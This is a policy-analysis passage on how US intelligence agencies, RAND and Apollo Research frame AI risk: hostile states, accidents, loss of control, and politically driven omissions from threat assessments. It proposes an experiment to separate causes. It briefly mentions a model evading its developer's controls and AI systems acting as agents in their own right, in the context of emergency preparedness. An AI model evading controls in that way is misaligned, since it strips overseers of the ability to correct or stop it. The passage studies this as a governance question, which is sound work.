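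The agencies also warn about dangers that don't come from enemies. They write that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of a pathogen, that extreme weather will indirectly drive migration, and that Ebola could spread to new regions. Analysts working under the same standards can therefore write about accidents and natural hazards when they think these matter, so a focus on intent probably doesn't explain why they say so little about accidents with AI.

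### Security researchers and loss of control

Contrary to the charge, some people trained in security have studied loss of control of AI rather than hostile states. RAND, whose president came from the intelligence agencies' research funder, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Its researchers found no clear agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. They also found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for escalating an incident, so a developer that saw a model evade its controls might not know whether to call the government.

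In another RAND project, the "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis scenario. Exercises like this are useful for finding out who would have the authority to shut a system down, which officials should not have to settle during a real emergency.

RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd have also described five hard national security problems that artificial general intelligence would create. Two are new weapons and shifts in power between countries, but another is AI systems that act as agents in their own right. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, they presented this work at Harvard with Jeff Alstott, the former IARPA programme manager.

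RAND has also published work on ordinary failures, including a paper on what can go wrong when organisations adopt AI. The paper cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. It puts deliberate misuse among the "other categories" of risk, outside its main subject.

The field of AI safety can also influence the field of national security. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, describe loss of control as a future threat to national security and offer officials tools to prepare for it. They cite a Californian law and a US Senate bill as signs that legislators are interested. Presenting loss of control as a security threat brings it to the attention of officials who would ignore a paper about machine ethics.

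Calling loss of control a threat could also lead officials to prepare for a sudden attack by a rogue machine and overlook a supply system that slowly makes worse decisions because nobody checks it. They may also classify information that outside researchers need. Both problems are more likely if security agencies take over the subject completely.

National security work includes loss of control, so it is too broad to claim that national security methods leave no room for dangers without an enemy. The evidence of neglect is stronger for social harms. A biased hiring program or a polluting data centre is hard to present as a national emergency, and few of the security researchers who work on loss of control have studied such cases.

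### RAND's assessment of global catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked the executive branch to assess dangers to civilisation over the next 30 years. The law covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, and threats from new technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. RAND wrote the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the Department of Homeland Security.

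Its researchers included AI among the hazards and described it as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems. They thought AI could make a war, a pandemic or a political crisis harder to manage, even if no single machine caused it. They wrote that such chaos "does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI".

This picture differs from the Annual Threat Assessment's account of a contest with China, although it comes from an organisation with close ties to the Pentagon and an agency responsible for domestic security. The two documents had different instructions, and when Congress asked about accidents and a 30-year period, the researchers wrote about more than hostile states.

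### The case for the agencies' modest view

Ken Klippenstein, a journalist who covers national security, thinks the intelligence agencies have described AI better than its loudest critics. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), he argues that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". The Annual Threat Assessment does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising, and he considers the omission sound judgement rather than neglect.

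The argument relies partly on incentives. When AI companies warn of catastrophe, they get publicity and regulation that protects them by hurting smaller rivals. Supporters of freely downloadable models gain if governments reject licensing rules. Klippenstein admits that intelligence agencies also have reason to exaggerate threats, since frightened legislators tend to approve larger budgets. If even these agencies do not warn of an AI apocalypse, that is some evidence against one.

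Klippenstein also cites the DHS's list of five AI problems: disinformation and election interference, cyber operations and financial crime, extremist recruitment, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and attacks on AI systems. The first four existed long before chatbots. People who worry mainly about extinction could neglect such problems, which are already hurting people.

This is a good argument about the near future, and the attacks of late 2026 partly support it. The NCSC found old methods working faster and more cheaply rather than new kinds of attack. But even if AI only magnifies existing threats, the harm could grow a great deal. If AI doubled the number of attackers, the attempts each one made, the chance that each attempt succeeded and the damage per success, total harm would be 16 times as high. That increase might overwhelm hospitals that can cope with the current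 level of attacks.

The argument is much weaker about the distant future, because the agencies were mainly describing the next year. Their silence about superintelligence is poor evidence of what they would say if asked about 2050. RAND's remark about chaos is also less reassuring than Klippenstein suggests. Its researchers were saying that serious trouble could come without superintelligent AI, which doesn't imply that superintelligent AI would be safe.

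Klippenstein quotes three remarks about AI from the assessment and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies say about AI's dangers. The assessment also says that AI and quantum computing open up new risks "across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests". The agencies do not explain those risks, so their view of the danger may be vague rather than modest. An official cannot tell from the published text whether the agencies studied loss of control and thought it unlikely, or hardly studied it.

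### Methods, people, laws, funders and governments

A focus on hostile states could have at least five causes. Analysts may use methods for finding an enemy, or organisations may hire people who have spent their careers studying enemies. The law may determine what an agency covers, a funder or client may choose the questions, or a new government may decide that some dangers no longer matter. Each cause needs a different remedy, so retraining analysts would be wasted effort if a minister had ordered the focus.

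The clearest evidence about governments comes from comparing the 2024 and 2026 Annual Threat Assessments. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments were likely to use generative AI for repression abroad, and might use AI to produce fake content and watch their own citizens. By 2026 these warnings had almost disappeared, although AI as a whole received more attention. Defense One reports that the Trump administration and the Republican party had dismantled efforts against misinformation during those two years.

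The agencies had the same analytic standards and legal duty to report in both years, so neither can easily explain the change. The danger had not gone away either, since a senior European Union official was still warning about AI and "cognitive warfare" that week. A change of government is the most likely explanation, though only a few reports are available for comparison and new senior staff may have had their own priorities.

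This example also complicates the charge that intelligence methods narrow attention to hostile states. Such states are often behind AI disinformation, so dropping it from the list for political reasons narrowed the assessment, but not in the direction that critics of these methods would predict.

Comparing the Annual Threat Assessment with RAND's catastrophic risk assessment gives similar evidence about legal mandates, but it is weaker because the two documents had different authors as well as different instructions. There is also similar evidence about forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has used the tournament method to ask about cybercrime, democratic backsliding, catastrophic harm from AI, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The method can handle questions that don't involve a hostile state, so the RAND platform's emphasis on hostile states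 must have come from something other than the method.

The platform's clients are one plausible source of the focus on hostile states. The platform chose its topics while working with people in the US government, and *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes it as part of what RAND offers to "warfighters, the intelligence community, and analysts across government". A platform that serves soldiers will probably include questions about foreign armies. Open Philanthropy, which had paid to launch CSET, also commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list with its own section on safety and alignment. So the same funder could support quite different sets of questions, depending on what it asked for.

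The evidence about people is mixed. Beth Sanner, a former deputy director for national intelligence, moderated an INFER event, *Fireside Chat*, about what it means to "win the AI race". But Alstott, who also came from intelligence, has helped present work on AI systems that act for themselves. Someone's previous job may affect what they notice first without determining what they study later.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

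An experiment could separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the people using them. Researchers could recruit one group with intelligence experience and another without it, and ask everyone to list ten dangers from AI. They would randomly assign half of each group to fill in an adversary model first, while the other half started with a blank page. They would then count how many of each person's ten dangers involved no hostile actor.

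| | Adversary model | Blank page |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence background | 2 | 5 |
| Other background | 3 | 6 |

Here, using the adversary model lowers the average number of such dangers listed by three, while an intelligence background lowers it by only one. An agency with these results should change its forms before its hiring. If the averages were instead 2 and 3 in the top row and 5 and 6 in the bottom row, analysts' backgrounds would matter more than the method, and the agency should recruit more widely.

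Such an experiment would not test the influence of laws or ministers. To test the effect of a mandate, an agency could give similar teams the same evidence and standards, then ask some to assess AI over one year and others over 30. If the longer period was enough to make teams include loss of control and the concentration of power, Congress could fix much of the problem by asking for a second report covering that period.

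Drafts of the 2026 assessment would be the best evidence about political pressure. If analysts wrote about AI disinformation in an early draft and a political appointee took it out, the cause of the omission would be plain. If no draft mentioned it, the analysts may have judged it unimportant or guessed that their superiors did not want to hear about it. Interviews could help distinguish those explanations, though few serving analysts would be free to talk.

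Researchers should also look at budgets and staff, because page counts are a crude measure of attention. However much an agency writes about human control, it could employ fifty people to work on it or nobody. AISI's record after its name change suggests that an organization's work can differ greatly from its label. The public knows how the American intelligence agencies label their work but has very little information about the work itself.
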